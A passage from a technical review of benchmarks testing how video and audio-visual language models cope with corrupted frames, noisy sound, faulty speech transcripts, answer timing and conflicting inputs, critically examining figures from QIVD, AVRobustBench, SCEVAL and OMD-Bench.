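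Even this benefit may depend on how the damage was distributed. The researchers damaged only 40% to 60% of the frames in each video, so Robust-TO always had clear ones to choose from. Fog that lasts for a whole journey leaves no clear frames, and the test included no fog, rain or snow.

Random noise creates sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so it should make a frame seem less blurred and less occluded than it is. Yet Robust-TO lost only 3.3 points under noise, about as much as under other damage, which suggests that something besides the frame scores protected it.

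The paper reports that its damage scores work much better than two standard measures of image quality, but its figures conflict. The Qwen2.5-VL version of Robust-TO scores 53.4% to 55.8% on the five kinds of damage in that comparison, but 46.1% to 48.3% in the main results. If the lower figures are right, BRISQUE, one of the standard measures, did slightly better on average than the paper's damage scores.

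### VUDG: the same kinds of question on different footage

ROVA and Robust-TO both use artificially damaged video frames. In *VUDG*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead collected existing videos from 11 visual domains. To make the domains comparable, they used one list of everyday activities, such as riding a bicycle or feeding a pet, to choose videos for every domain, and used the same four types of question, about actions, attributes, objects and the order of events.

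The test has 1,532 clips and 4,703 questions, each with six options, so guessing would score about 17%. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of the models tested, without training on VUDG.

| Visual style | Viewpoint | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual environment: 75.4% | First-person: 79.8% | Fog: 77.2% |
| Film or television: 72.3% | Surveillance: 73.3% | Snow: 73.7% |
| Cartoon: 71.3% | Shaky camera: 68.1% | Rain: 71.0% |
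| Game: 61.4% | | Night: 69.7% |

The best and worst domains are 18.4 points apart, but bad weather is not especially hard. The model did better in fog than in nine of the other ten domains. The ranking of domains also varies between models. VideoLLaMA3-7B had its lowest score on surveillance footage (58.4%), where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored slightly above its own average.

These gaps can't be treated as losses like those in the earlier experiments, because VUDG has no domain of ordinary daylight footage to serve as a baseline. The questions also differ between domains, even though their types are the same, so the ones about games may be harder. The results show that a model's average can hide large differences between kinds of footage, but they don't show how much fog or a shaky camera reduces accuracy.

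### Damage missing from the training data

A developer can't list every way a camera's view might go wrong, so it matters whether training on some kinds of damage helps with others. ROVA tested this by training Qwen3-VL-13B on only two of its four families of damage at a time. The table shows the model's accuracy on all four, with "new" marking those left out of training. The first row comes from the main ROVA results.

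| Damage used in training | Weather | Occlusion | Camera motion | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42% | 35% | 39% | 43% |
| Weather and occlusion | 54.2% | 50.4% | 52.9% (new) | 53.6% (new) |
| Weather and camera motion | 53.9% | 52.5% (new) | 53.3% | 52.8% (new) |
| Occlusion and lighting | 53.2% (new) | 50.2% | 52.5% (new) | 54.9% |
| Random masks of a fixed shape | 46.9% | 43.2% | 45.4% | 47.1% |

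The models did nearly as well on types of damage they hadn't trained on as on types they had. The model that had never trained on occlusion handled it better than the two that had, so differences of a couple of points here probably mean little. Training with random masks also helped, though less, which suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from training with almost any damage, or from the extra training alone.

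This is encouraging, but the new families came from the same software as the others and covered the same kinds of video. VUDG is a harder test because its domains reflect real differences in footage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on some domains and tested them on others in the same group. For example, they trained on fog, night and rain and tested on snow.

Fine-tuning on several domains improved VideoLLaMA2-7B's accuracy on the domains left out but reduced Qwen2.5-VL-3B's. VideoLLaMA2's average rose from 33.4% without fine-tuning to 66.9%, compared with only 60.9% when it trained on a single domain. Qwen2.5-VL's average fell from 69.2% to 61.4%, and its accuracy on snow fell from 70.0% to 55.5%. VideoLLaMA2 started so low that it may have improved partly by learning how to answer six-option questions. Qwen2.5-VL's decline shows that fine-tuning on several kinds of footage can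 make an already capable model worse on another kind.

Besides artificially damaged videos, GRAPE-Bench includes 572 driving videos, almost all filmed in real rain, snow, fog or darkness. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly answered 87.8% of the 1,716 questions about these driving videos, so current models can often cope with such footage.

Success in artificial weather did not reliably predict success in real weather. Gemma 4 31B beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in artificial rain, snow, fog and night, but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in the real versions. The scenes and questions also differed, so the artificial effects may not be the only reason for the reversal.

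Training on artificial damage did help, however. When He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on their damaged videos, its accuracy on the real footage rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, with gains in all four conditions. Some of the gain may come from practice on similar driving questions. They also tried a method closer to ROVA, in which the model answered from damaged video while a fixed copy, given the clean video and the correct answer, guided its wording. This method reached 80.4%, so it had no clear advantage over simple fine-tuning.

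At a high learning rate, too much training made the model worse on real footage. Extending training from half a pass through the data to two passes lowered accuracy on real footage from 77.8% to 75.0%, below the original model's 76.7%, even though accuracy on new artificially damaged videos rose from 85.7% to 87.4%. Two passes at a much lower learning rate gave almost the same accuracy on artificial damage, 87.3%, but 81.8% on real footage. A developer who tested only on artificial damage could not have told which of the two models would do better on real footage.

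## QIVD: questions spoken live to a camera

In the experiments so far, transcription errors and missing frames had separate causes, but in a live assistant one ASR model can cause both. When someone points a phone at something and asks about it, the assistant has to work out both what they asked and when to answer. If it answers as soon as the question ends, it may stop processing video before the event they asked about has happened.

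*Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?* (Pourreza, Dagli et al., 2025) introduced the Qualcomm Interactive Video Dataset (QIVD) to test this. Crowd workers filmed videos with a phone or laptop and, in each one, asked a single question aloud about what they were showing, such as "What am I pointing at?" or "How many times did I clap?" The dataset has 2,900 clips, which last 5.1 seconds on average. Each clip comes with a human transcript of the question, a human answer, and the time at which a viewer has seen enough to answer.

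### One ASR model, two faults

The baseline system has three steps:

1. Streaming Whisper, a version of Whisper adapted for live sound, transcribes the soundtrack in chunks of a quarter of a second.
2. When it detects the end of the question, the software cuts the video there.
3. A language model receives the transcribed question and the video up to the cut, and answers.

Pourreza and colleagues give the example of someone who asks "What action is this?" before performing the action. Suppose the speaker finishes the question at 1.8 seconds and waves from 2.6 to 3.8 seconds, and a human annotator marks 3.5 seconds as the time to answer. If Streaming Whisper detects the end of the question at 2.0 seconds, the model receives only the first two seconds of video, which show the speaker standing still.

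Taking more frames per second would not help, because every frame comes from before the wave. Even with a perfect transcript, the model would have nothing to base its answer on. If the ASR model also transcribed the question as "What fraction is this?", the system would have both a faulty transcript and missing frames.

The timing error for a clip is:

Timing error = time at which the system answers − time marked by the annotator

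In the example, the difference is 2.0 − 3.5 = −1.5 seconds, and the minus sign means the system answered too early. Early errors do more damage than late ones, which keep the speaker waiting but usually leave the evidence in the video.

Early errors are also more common. In 2,054 of the 2,900 clips (71%), Streaming Whisper placed the end of the question at or before the annotator's time. It was at least half a second early in 1,351 clips, at least one second early in 745 and at least two seconds early in 186. The baseline's mean absolute timing error was 0.83 seconds across all clips. Its early answers were 0.94 seconds too early on average, and its late ones 0.61 seconds too late.

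The delay depends on the type of question. On average, questions about whether an object is present become answerable 77% of the way through a clip. Questions that involve counting an action, such as clapping, become answerable 92% of the way through, because the speaker has to finish the action first.

### What the two faults cost together

Pourreza and colleagues tested 17 models twice on the same videos, first with the baseline's text and timing, then with the human transcript and the annotator's time. The table shows the share of correct answers for eight of the models.

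| Model | ASR text and timing | Human text and timing | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.72% | 60.07% | +6.35 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 50.59% | 56.38% | +5.79 |
| VideoLLaMA2-72B | 46.52% | 50.83% | +4.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.90% | 50.62% | +5.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 43.97% | 45.90% | +1.93 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 43.34% | 50.07% | +6.73 |
| Video-LLaVA | 20.28% | 15.00% | −5.28 |
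| VideoChat | 3.69% | 3.52% | −0.17 |

Fifteen of the 17 models did 1.9 to 6.7 points better with the human text and timing. Qwen2.5-Omni gained the least. Because it can process audio directly, it may have checked the transcript against the spoken question, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

The two exceptions are weak evidence that faulty input can help. VideoChat's difference amounts to five questions, and it reverses when a different language model marks the answers. Video-LLaVA's decline is larger and appears whichever model marks the answers. However, its METEOR score, which measures how much its wording overlaps with the reference answers, also fell from 27.2 to 2.9 out of 100. It was probably answering in a different form, perhaps in one or two words, so something besides input quality may have changed.

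Qwen3-8B, a language model, marked the answers in the table. It accepted 59% of a sample of 300 GPT-4o answers, while human raters accepted 64%, so the scores may be a few points too low. The differences between the columns are more reliable, because the same model marked both.

We can't tell from the table which fault did more harm, because the text and the timing change together. The transcripts were mostly good. Streaming Whisper scored 91.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the human wording a transcript reproduces in the same order. But the questions average only six words, so a single wrong word can change a question's meaning.

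Most of the gap between models and people is not due to the ASR model. A person without special expertise scored 87.33% on 300 of the questions. Even with the human text and timing, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27 points lower, about four times the difference that the ASR model made.

Much of this remaining gap comes from questions about things that happen over time. With human text and timing, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.1% on questions about objects and written text, and 46.4% on questions about actions, sounds and scenes. The person scored 88.4% and 86.5% on the same two groups. On counting actions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 20.1% and the person 85.7%. GPT-4o scored 7.6%, but it received four frames per clip, about a second apart, which is too few to count quick actions, as in Moment-Video.

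Newer models score higher. The Decoder, a technology news site, reproduces a chart from the Qwen team in which Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores 68.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 66.2. Both would still be well below the human score, though the Qwen team may have used different settings or a different grader.

### Timing on its own

Pourreza and colleagues isolated the second fault by varying only when the model answered. According to the project page for *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?*, accurate timing "substantially improves performance", and models that answer prematurely do poorly. Bad timing therefore hurts performance even when transcript errors are not the cause.

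In another test, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B frames from a limited stretch of video around the moment of the question. This gives an idea of how much worse a model does when it sees too little of the clip.

| Video supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds either side | 38.3% |
| 1 second either side | 42.0% |
| 2 seconds either side | 60.4% |
| 3 seconds either side | 61.2% |
| 4 seconds either side | 60.8% |
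| 5 seconds either side | 60.0% |
| Full video | 60.0% |

Extending the stretch from one second to two on each side added 18 points, and extending it further made almost no difference. Three seconds on each side covers most of a five-second clip. These scores are comparable only with one another, because the full-video figure matches the result from an earlier, more lenient marker, and the same model scores 50.6% in the main results.

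The test removes video from before the question as well as after it, so it overstates how much an early cut would lower scores. The baseline keeps everything up to the cut. Nearly two-thirds of QIVD's questions are about objects, which are often in view by the time the speaker stops talking. That probably explains why bad text and bad timing together lowered most models' scores by only about six points. The drop would probably be larger for an assistant that mostly answers questions about actions.

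### Teaching a model to wait

Because the end of the question is an unreliable cue for when to answer, Pourreza and colleagues trained a model to decide this itself. Their Stream-Qwen-Omni is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that receives audio and video in one-second chunks, with no separate ASR model. After each chunk, it produces either an answer or a marker that means "keep watching".

The researchers made the training examples from the annotated times. In one clip, the speaker asks about an object in their left hand, and the question can be answered from 3.8 seconds onward. The correct output is the waiting marker for the first three chunks, "You are holding a Rubik's cube in your left hand" for the fourth, and the waiting marker for the rest. They trained only the parts that connect the sound and pictures to the language model, plus the layer that turns tokens into numbers.

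The average timing error fell from 0.83 to 0.52 seconds. (The project page gives these figures as 83 and 52 milliseconds, which appears to be a mistake.) Early answers improved most, from 0.94 to 0.62 seconds too early, while late answers went from 0.61 to 0.53 seconds too late.

This result is less impressive than it looks because QIVD's clips are so alike. Nearly all last about five seconds, and the time to answer is usually a little over four seconds in. Based on the published averages and spreads, a system that ignored the video and always answered at 4.2 seconds would have an average error of roughly 0.6 seconds, beating the ASR baseline and coming close to the trained model. The average error therefore doesn't show whether Stream-Qwen-Omni learned to recognise when it has seen enough or learned roughly when answers are due in these clips.

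The one-second chunks also limit timing precision. A model that always picked the right chunk and replied at the end of it would still be about half a second late on average.

*StreamOV* (2026) leaves the main model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, unchanged and trains only a small add-on that decides at each step whether the model should respond or stay silent. The add-on has 18.9 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the main model's 30 billion.

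*PACE* (2026) requires no training. It has the model draft an answer as the video arrives and puts each draft through three checks:

- Stability: does the model give the same answer repeatedly, or did it produce this one by chance?
- Grounding: can the model reach the answer again from the frames it cited as evidence?
- Completion: has the event finished, or could later video change the answer?

The third check is for answers that come too soon, which the other two checks can't detect. Suppose someone asks how many times they will tap a beaker, and taps it three times. After the second tap, "two" is a stable answer that the frames fully support, but it is wrong because the person hasn't finished. The system can't tell this from the answer itself, so it has to judge whether the tapping is over.

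Ordinary accuracy can also hide bad timing, since a model may guess correctly before it has seen the evidence. In *StreamReady*, Azad, Vineet and Rawat (2026) therefore propose a score that measures correctness and penalizes answers given before the evidence appears or long after it. In one of their examples, several models have similar accuracy, but those that answered early or late score much lower.

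Live question answering remains hard for models when they are scored on both quality and timeliness. *OmniInteract* (2026) tested models on 250 videos with the questions in the soundtrack, as in QIVD. The models had no access to later video. The best overall score was 0.368. On tasks that need a series of answers to one request, such as guiding someone through the steps of a job, the best score was 0.052.

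### Adding the sound

Pourreza and colleagues also tested whether a model answers better when given the clip's audio. They ran VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV, which takes both audio and video, on each question with and without the soundtrack, and gave it the human transcript of the question both times.

Adding the sound made this model's answers worse. The model can't transcribe speech, and the soundtrack of a QIVD clip is mostly someone asking a question that the model already has as text, so the audio was probably closer to noise than to information.

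The researchers then fine-tuned the model on QIVD. They divided the clips into five groups, trained on four (about 2,320 clips) and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every group. They trained the language model and the audio components but left the visual encoder unchanged. After fine-tuning, the model did better with sound than without it.

The benefit of fine-tuning varied widely by question type. The last column of the table gives the published gains as approximate numbers of questions.

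| Type of question | Gain from fine-tuning, in points | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective ("Does this outfit look good?") | 23.3 | 10 |
| Needing sound ("What sound am I making?") | 17.4 | 4 |
| Counting actions | 17.0 | 38 |
| Purpose or meaning of an action | 10.0 | 11 |
| Scene | 2.6 | 1 |
| Attributes of objects | 1.2 | 7 |

The gain on questions that need sound is based on only four answers, so it is very weak evidence that the model learned to use the audio. The gain on counting questions is better supported, although the fine-tuned model still got only 29.9% of them right. The largest gain, on subjective questions, may come partly from learning what sort of reply the marker accepts, since the marker was told to accept friendly, relevant answers to these questions.

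Some of the benefits of sound are hard to explain. With the soundtrack, the fine-tuned model scored 10.1 points higher on counting objects and 9.5 points higher on detecting them. Hearing someone ask how many pens are on a table shouldn't make the pens easier to count, especially when the model already has the question in writing.

One possible explanation is that the researchers fine-tuned the model with sound and then removed the sound for the comparison. Removing an input that a model was trained with can lower its score even if the input contains little useful information. A fairer test would fine-tune a second model without sound and compare the two. Pourreza and colleagues conclude that processing sound and pictures separately limits existing systems, but this experiment can't establish that because it doesn't include a system that processes them separately and was fine-tuned on the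 same clips.

### Familiar clips and unfamiliar ones

The fine-tuning results show that domain shift was part of the problem. Developers train most video models on finished recordings, with the question supplied as text. After fine-tuning on a few thousand clips of people talking to a camera, one model benefited from the soundtrack that had previously hurt its performance, and another model's timing improved. The small gains on objects and scenes fit this explanation, because a mug looks much the same in a QIVD clip as in any other video.

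But the researchers tested both fine-tuned models only on more QIVD clips, which closely resemble the training clips. Workers recorded all the clips under the same instructions, and reviewers removed any with unclear speech, severe motion blur or other people in view. The software also assigned clips to the five groups by file name, not by who recorded them. If a worker contributed several clips, the same person and kitchen could appear in both training and testing.

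In their conference slides, Pourreza and colleagues list three limits of the dataset: controlled recording conditions, few questions of some types, and possible bias in the speakers' age, gender and ethnicity. All the questions are in English. The experiments therefore don't show how the fine-tuned models would cope with a noisy street, another language, or two people talking at once. They also don't show whether fine-tuning made the models worse at other kinds of video, as it did for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VUDG.

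Timing is the skill most likely to fail outside the dataset. A cook might ask "Is this done?" and turn the steak over 20 seconds later. A model that has learned to answer about four seconds into a recording would reply long before the cooked side came into view. Testing Stream-Qwen-Omni on recordings with longer and more varied delays would show whether it waits for the evidence to appear.

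## SCEVAL and AVRobustBench: damage to several inputs at once

Heavy rain can hide the road from a car's camera and drown out an approaching siren. Most of the experiments so far varied one fault and left the other inputs intact. Three benchmarks test what happens when several inputs go wrong together or contradict one another.

### Related damage to sound and picture

Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025), in *AVROBUSTBENCH*, applied 15 kinds of damage to video clips. Each kind affects the sound and the picture in related ways. Rain, for example, puts streaks on the frames and the noise of a downpour on the soundtrack. There are three groups:

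- digital: four kinds of random noise, and heavy compression
- environmental: snow, frost, splashing water, wind, rain and an underwater effect
- human: a concert, smoke with alarms, a crowd, and "interference", in which frames tilt and the sound cuts out

Each kind of damage has five levels of severity. For most kinds, the amount of added noise depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the original sound relative to that of the noise. At the mildest level the original sound is 10,000 times as powerful as the noise, and at the harshest the two are equally powerful.

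The task is to recognise what is happening in a clip, such as a baby laughing, without a transcript. Most of the systems tested are classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes, but two are audio-visual language models, VideoLLaMA2 and PandaGPT. The table shows accuracy on 14,046 clips from VGGSound, which has 309 classes, and 3,111 from Kinetics-Sounds, which has 32. The "damaged" figures are averages over all 15 kinds of damage at the harshest level.

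| System | VGGSound: clean | Damaged | Kinetics-Sounds: clean | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV-MAE (classifier) | 65.5% | 35.5% | 88.1% | 58.2% |
| EquiAV (classifier) | 61.9% | 33.8% | 86.0% | 63.7% |
| VideoLLaMA2 (language model) | 55.8% | 33.8% | 76.4% | 45.9% |
| PandaGPT (language model) | 11.9% | 5.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |

VideoLLaMA2 lost about two-fifths of its original score on each set, much like the classifiers, but different kinds of damage lowered its score most. On Kinetics-Sounds, smoke lowered its accuracy to 18.0% and CAV-MAE's only to 48.2%, while compression left VideoLLaMA2 at 53.8% and CAV-MAE at 44.9%. Tests on classifiers are therefore a poor guide to which kinds of damage will most affect a language model.

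The language models' scores also depend on how the researchers matched replies to classes. For VGGSound, they asked the models which class a video belonged to without listing the classes, then used CLIP to find the class name closest to the reply, so a sensible description could be matched to the wrong class. Both models are also several years old.

People coped much better. Thirty volunteers identified about 89% of 30 difficult clips at the harshest level of damage. They chose from 20 labels instead of 309, so their score isn't directly comparable, but it shows that much of the information survived.

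### When no clean input is left

Maharana and colleagues also damaged CAV-MAE's inputs one at a time. The table shows how many percentage points it lost.

| Clips | Picture damaged | Sound damaged | Sum of the two | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound | 9.5 | 15.0 | 24.5 | 30.0 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 12.6 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 30.0 |

Damaging both inputs reduced performance by more than the two separate losses added together, presumably because a model can rely on the clean input when only one is damaged. On Kinetics-Sounds, the combined loss was about one and a half times the sum. A developer who tested each fault separately would have underestimated the harm. The researchers didn't run this comparison on the language models.

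### Adjusting a model while it works

ROVA trains a model on damaged video in advance. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts a model during use, on new data without correct answers. Maharana and colleagues propose a method of this kind, AV2C, which relies on the model's own uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to a class, and the sum runs over all the classes. H is zero when the model is certain and highest when it considers every class equally likely. AV2C works through the clips in batches of 16:

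1. The model classifies each clip, and the software calculates H.
2. The software ignores clips with an H above 0.4 log C, where C is the number of classes. Among the rest, it gives more weight to those with a lower H.
3. It also ignores clips whose predictions closely resemble the average of recent ones, so that similar clips don't dominate.
4. It adjusts the model to lower H on the remaining clips. It changes only the weights that control how the model combines parts of the sound and picture.

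With four classes, the limit is 0.55. If the model assigns a clip a 90% probability of being a dog and 10% of being a wolf, H is 0.33, so the software uses the clip. If the model assigns 50% to each, H is 0.69 and the software skips the clip.

The limit matters because making a model more confident in a wrong guess makes the mistake harder to correct. TENT, an earlier method without such a limit, lowered CAV-MAE's accuracy on damaged VGGSound clips from 35.5% to 19.1%. AV2C raised accuracy on the same clips to 44.1%, recovering about 8.5 of the 30 points lost to the damage. EATA, an older method that also favours confident predictions, reached 43.0%, so most of AV2C's gain probably comes from favouring confident predictions and not from its other features. On Kinetics-Sounds, AV2C raised accuracy from 58.2% to 62.3%, the same as READ, an earlier audio-visual method.

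In these tests, the researchers restored the original model before each new kind of damage. Someone using a model outdoors wouldn't know when to do that. Without the resets, AV2C still scored 42.3% on VGGSound and 59.8% on Kinetics-Sounds, where it scored slightly above the unadapted model. READ fell to 33.9% on Kinetics-Sounds, and TENT fell to 0.4% on VGGSound, about the same as guessing.

AVRobustBench tested adaptation only on CAV-MAE. AV2C would need changes to work on a language model that writes free text, because such a model has no fixed list of classes over which to calculate H.

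### SCEVAL and what its "text" contains

*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on multiple-choice questions about videos and still images with sound. Its benchmark, SCEVAL, began with 100 questions from each of three sources: Social-IQ (videos of social situations), VALOR (varied video clips) and OmniBench (still images with sound). Checkers removed questions with broken files, unclear answers or wording that gave the answer away, which left 273. The models received one frame per second, up to eight, along with the sound.

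The researchers applied 14 kinds of damage:

- text: typing errors, deleted words, shuffled words and broken-up sentences
- picture: random noise, blocked areas, low resolution, motion blur, poor focus, overexposure and darkness
- sound: removed sections, muted sections and distortion

Each kind has four severities, labelled 10, 30, 50 and 70. For word deletion, the label is the percentage of words removed.

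The paper's appendix shows that "text" means the question, not a transcript of the speech. The prompt consists of the question, the answer options, the picture and the sound, and the software damages only the question's wording. Some control tests refer to further "textual context", but the prompt has no place for any. Kang and colleagues also left out ASR-like errors, partly because imitating them would have required transcripts that some sources lack.

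SCEVAL therefore provides no direct evidence about faulty transcripts. Its text damage is closer to a misheard question, as in QIVD or in Bao's experiment with accented voices. Even that comparison is loose, because ASR software tends to replace words with similar-sounding ones, while SCEVAL deletes or scrambles words at random.

### One damaged input

At the highest severity, deleting words from the question lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 84.15% to 72.57%. For example, removing seven of the ten words in "Why did the woman laugh after the man sat down?" could leave "woman after down". The loss may not be larger because the answer options stay intact, so a model can often choose the one that best fits the clip.

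The table shows accuracy for four of the models with five kinds of damage at severity 70, and the average loss across all 14.

| Model | Undamaged | Words deleted | Words shuffled | Visual noise | Sound muted | Low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 73.6% | 80.6% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 67.8% | 73.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6% | 64.1% | 65.2% | 70.4% | 69.7% | 71.8% |
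| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 74.5% | 63.1% | 61.4% | 65.4% | 69.1% | 73.3% |
| Average loss, 14 models | – | 11.3 points | 11.2 points | 11.4 points | 7.5 points | 0.8 points |

Visual noise, deleted words and shuffled words did the most harm. Low resolution did very little, perhaps because few of the questions depend on fine detail. More accurate models were not necessarily more robust. The six Gemini models scored 10.9 points higher than the eight others on undamaged questions, but visual noise lowered their scores by almost the same amount, 11.6 points compared with 11.3 for the others.

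The models' losses can't be explained only by questions becoming impossible to answer. Kang and colleagues had people answer damaged versions of the questions, then compared them with the models on versions for which the original answer still held. The worst text damage lowered the models' scores by 10.7 points and people's by 1.8. The worst picture damage lowered the models' scores by 11.0 points and people's by 2.2.

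Deleting words lowered scores by 13.6 points in a separate test in which the models wrote their own answers, so the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the losses either.

### How discarding unreadable clips biases the scores

Before the models were scored, checkers rejected pictures and sounds too damaged for people to understand. At severity 70, they rejected 83% of the pictures with blocked areas, 56% of the muted soundtracks, 52% of the darkened pictures and 48% of the soundtracks with sections removed. They rejected only 2% of the pictures with random noise.

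Discarding questions that the damage has made unanswerable can make the damage look harmless or even helpful. Suppose a model answers 95% of 50 easy questions and 65% of 50 hard ones correctly, for an overall score of 80%. Muting the sound lowers its accuracy to 92% on the easy questions and 55% on the hard ones, but checkers discard 40 of the hard questions because the crucial sound is gone. The model's score on the remaining 60 is about 86%, six points higher than before, even though its accuracy fell on both kinds of question.

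Something like this probably happened in SCEVAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.3% with light visual noise and half the sound muted, about three points higher than with no damage. Kang and colleagues therefore treat the results for blocked areas, darkness, muting and removed sound as minimum estimates of the harm.

The checkers did not filter the damaged questions this way, so the main results probably overstate the harm of text damage relative to those four kinds. A fairer baseline would be the score on the undamaged versions of only the clips that passed the checks. The researchers used this baseline for their comparison with people, but their main tables use the score on all 273 questions.

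### Why the losses do not simply add

Kang and colleagues gave the four models in the table above 29 combinations of damage. To see whether the losses add up, they calculated what each model would score if they did:

Expected accuracy = undamaged accuracy − sum of the separate losses

Deleting 70% of the words lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by 13.6 points, and heavy visual noise lowered it by 13.2. If the two losses simply added up, applying both would have reduced its accuracy from 81.0% to about 54%, but it scored 71.4%. The researchers averaged such comparisons for each model and each combination of inputs. In all 16 averages, accuracy was higher than expected, by 0.9 to 22.6 points, though five of the differences could be due to chance.

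This is the opposite of what happened to CAV-MAE. If word deletion and visual noise cause errors on many of the same questions, the combined loss will be less than the sum of the separate losses, because each question counts only once. But overlap alone can't make the combined loss smaller than the loss from either fault by itself, and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 9.5 points to both together.

Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the same oddity. It scored 72.6% with 70% of the question's words missing, and 77.8% when heavy noise also covered the picture. It is hard to see why adding noise to the picture would help a model already missing most of the question. Discarded clips can't be the main reason, since checkers rejected so few noisy pictures. The tests of single and combined damage may have differed in a way the paper doesn't describe, which would make the comparison with the expected scores unreliable.

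Other figures in the paper conflict. The reported accuracies imply about 1,000 wrong answers on undamaged questions across the 14 models, whereas the breakdown of which questions the models missed is consistent with fewer than 600. The paper also reports that a damaged picture did more harm than no picture in all 14 models, but in its main results nine of them scored higher with the heaviest visual noise than with the picture removed. Small differences in SCEVAL's results may therefore be unreliable.

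### Lightly damaged questions with a noisy picture

The paper's central finding is that, with heavy visual noise, all 14 models did worse when the question had lost 30% of its words than when it had lost 70%, though the difference was small. The table shows how four of the models scored with each combination of word deletion and noise.

| Model | 30% deleted, light noise | 70% deleted, light noise | 30% deleted, heavy noise | 70% deleted, heavy noise |
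|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.1% | 76.5% | 76.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.6% | 72.5% | 70.1% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 68.0% | 70.4% | 63.0% | 65.9% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 63.5% | 65.1% |

One possible explanation is that the models relied on damaged text when it still looked plausible. If "Which instrument is not playing?" loses the word "not", it still makes sense but has a different answer. A model given an unclear picture may answer the new question. With 70% of the words missing, the question is obviously broken, and the model may rely more on the sound, the answer options and what remains of the picture. Kang and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on text when it is less damaged, but say the results don't establish the cause.

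The effect is also small. The gap ranged from 0.5 to 3.6 points across the 14 models, or roughly one to ten questions. All the models were tested on the same questions, and probably with the same random deletions, so a few unlucky deletions could have affected all of them. Fourteen results in the same direction are therefore much weaker evidence here than they would be from 14 independent experiments.

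The detailed results complicate the explanation further. The four models in the table also did worse with the lightly damaged question than with the heavily damaged one when the visual noise was light, so the effect doesn't depend on a badly spoiled picture. But when the researchers combined heavy visual noise with muting 30% or 50% of the sound, all four models did worse with the heavily damaged question, which had 70% of its words missing.

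That reversal could still fit the explanation. If models turn to the sound when a question is obviously broken, muting would remove their fallback. But discarded clips make the muted results harder to interpret. A better test would check whether the wrong answers would have been right for the question as the model received it.

### Whether models notice a conflict

SCEVAL required each answer to include a confidence rating of low, medium or high. For the same four models, the average share of wrong answers marked "high" rose from 17% with undamaged inputs to 32% with the worst combination of damage to all three inputs. As the models became less accurate, their confidence ratings also became less useful for spotting mistakes.

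*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tests whether models decline to answer when their inputs disagree. Its benchmark, OMD-Bench, uses 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or someone playing a guitar, that people can recognise equally well from a video, a sound or a written description. The description is separate from the question and is not a transcript. The researchers replaced one, two or all three inputs with clear material about other subjects, so a model might receive a video of a guitar, the sound of thunder and a description of a dog.

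Each question requires the model to recognise the subject and know a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar usually has. There are five options, one of which is to decline to answer. The researchers ran each of the 255 questions with all eight combinations of original and replaced inputs, once with real recordings and once with AI-generated ones, for 4,080 tests in total.

Human annotators decided when declining was the right response. The table compares their decisions with how often five of the ten models declined. For these results, the models were given real recordings and no prompt to reason step by step.

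| | No inputs replaced | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2% | 4.6% | 18.8% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.3% | 19.0% | 43.1% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 7.8% | 13.2% | 26.8% | 66.3% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 13.7% |
| Phi-4 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |

All the models declined to answer more often as more inputs were replaced, so they responded to the conflict. But with all three inputs replaced, VideoLLaMA2 and Phi-4 still answered more than 80% of the time. Gemini 2.0 declined most often in that case, but it also declined to answer nearly a fifth of the questions when two of its three inputs still agreed.

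The human standard is debatable when two inputs are replaced, because the three inputs may then show three different subjects with no indication of which is original. Often, only the answer options indicate which subject the question is about. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options for two Qwen models, accuracy with two inputs replaced fell from about 66% to about 6%. Declining to answer in that situation could be good judgement, so the results with all three inputs replaced are better evidence of overconfidence.

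The researchers also measured how much probability a model gave its chosen option. For Gemini 2.5, this was 99.8% with matching inputs and still 98.1% with all three inputs replaced. Its share of correct responses fell from 96.8% to 59.4%. Some of that confidence is justified, because the chosen option was often to decline. But a developer couldn't use the probability to separate Gemini's correct responses from its incorrect ones.

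Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. Gemini 2.0 answered more questions correctly when its inputs matched, but when all three inputs were replaced, it declined to answer 58.4% of the time, down from 80.9%. In six of the eight models whose probabilities were available, confidence rose to nearly 100% regardless of the inputs. This may be because a model is almost certain to choose an answer once it has generated reasoning that supports it.

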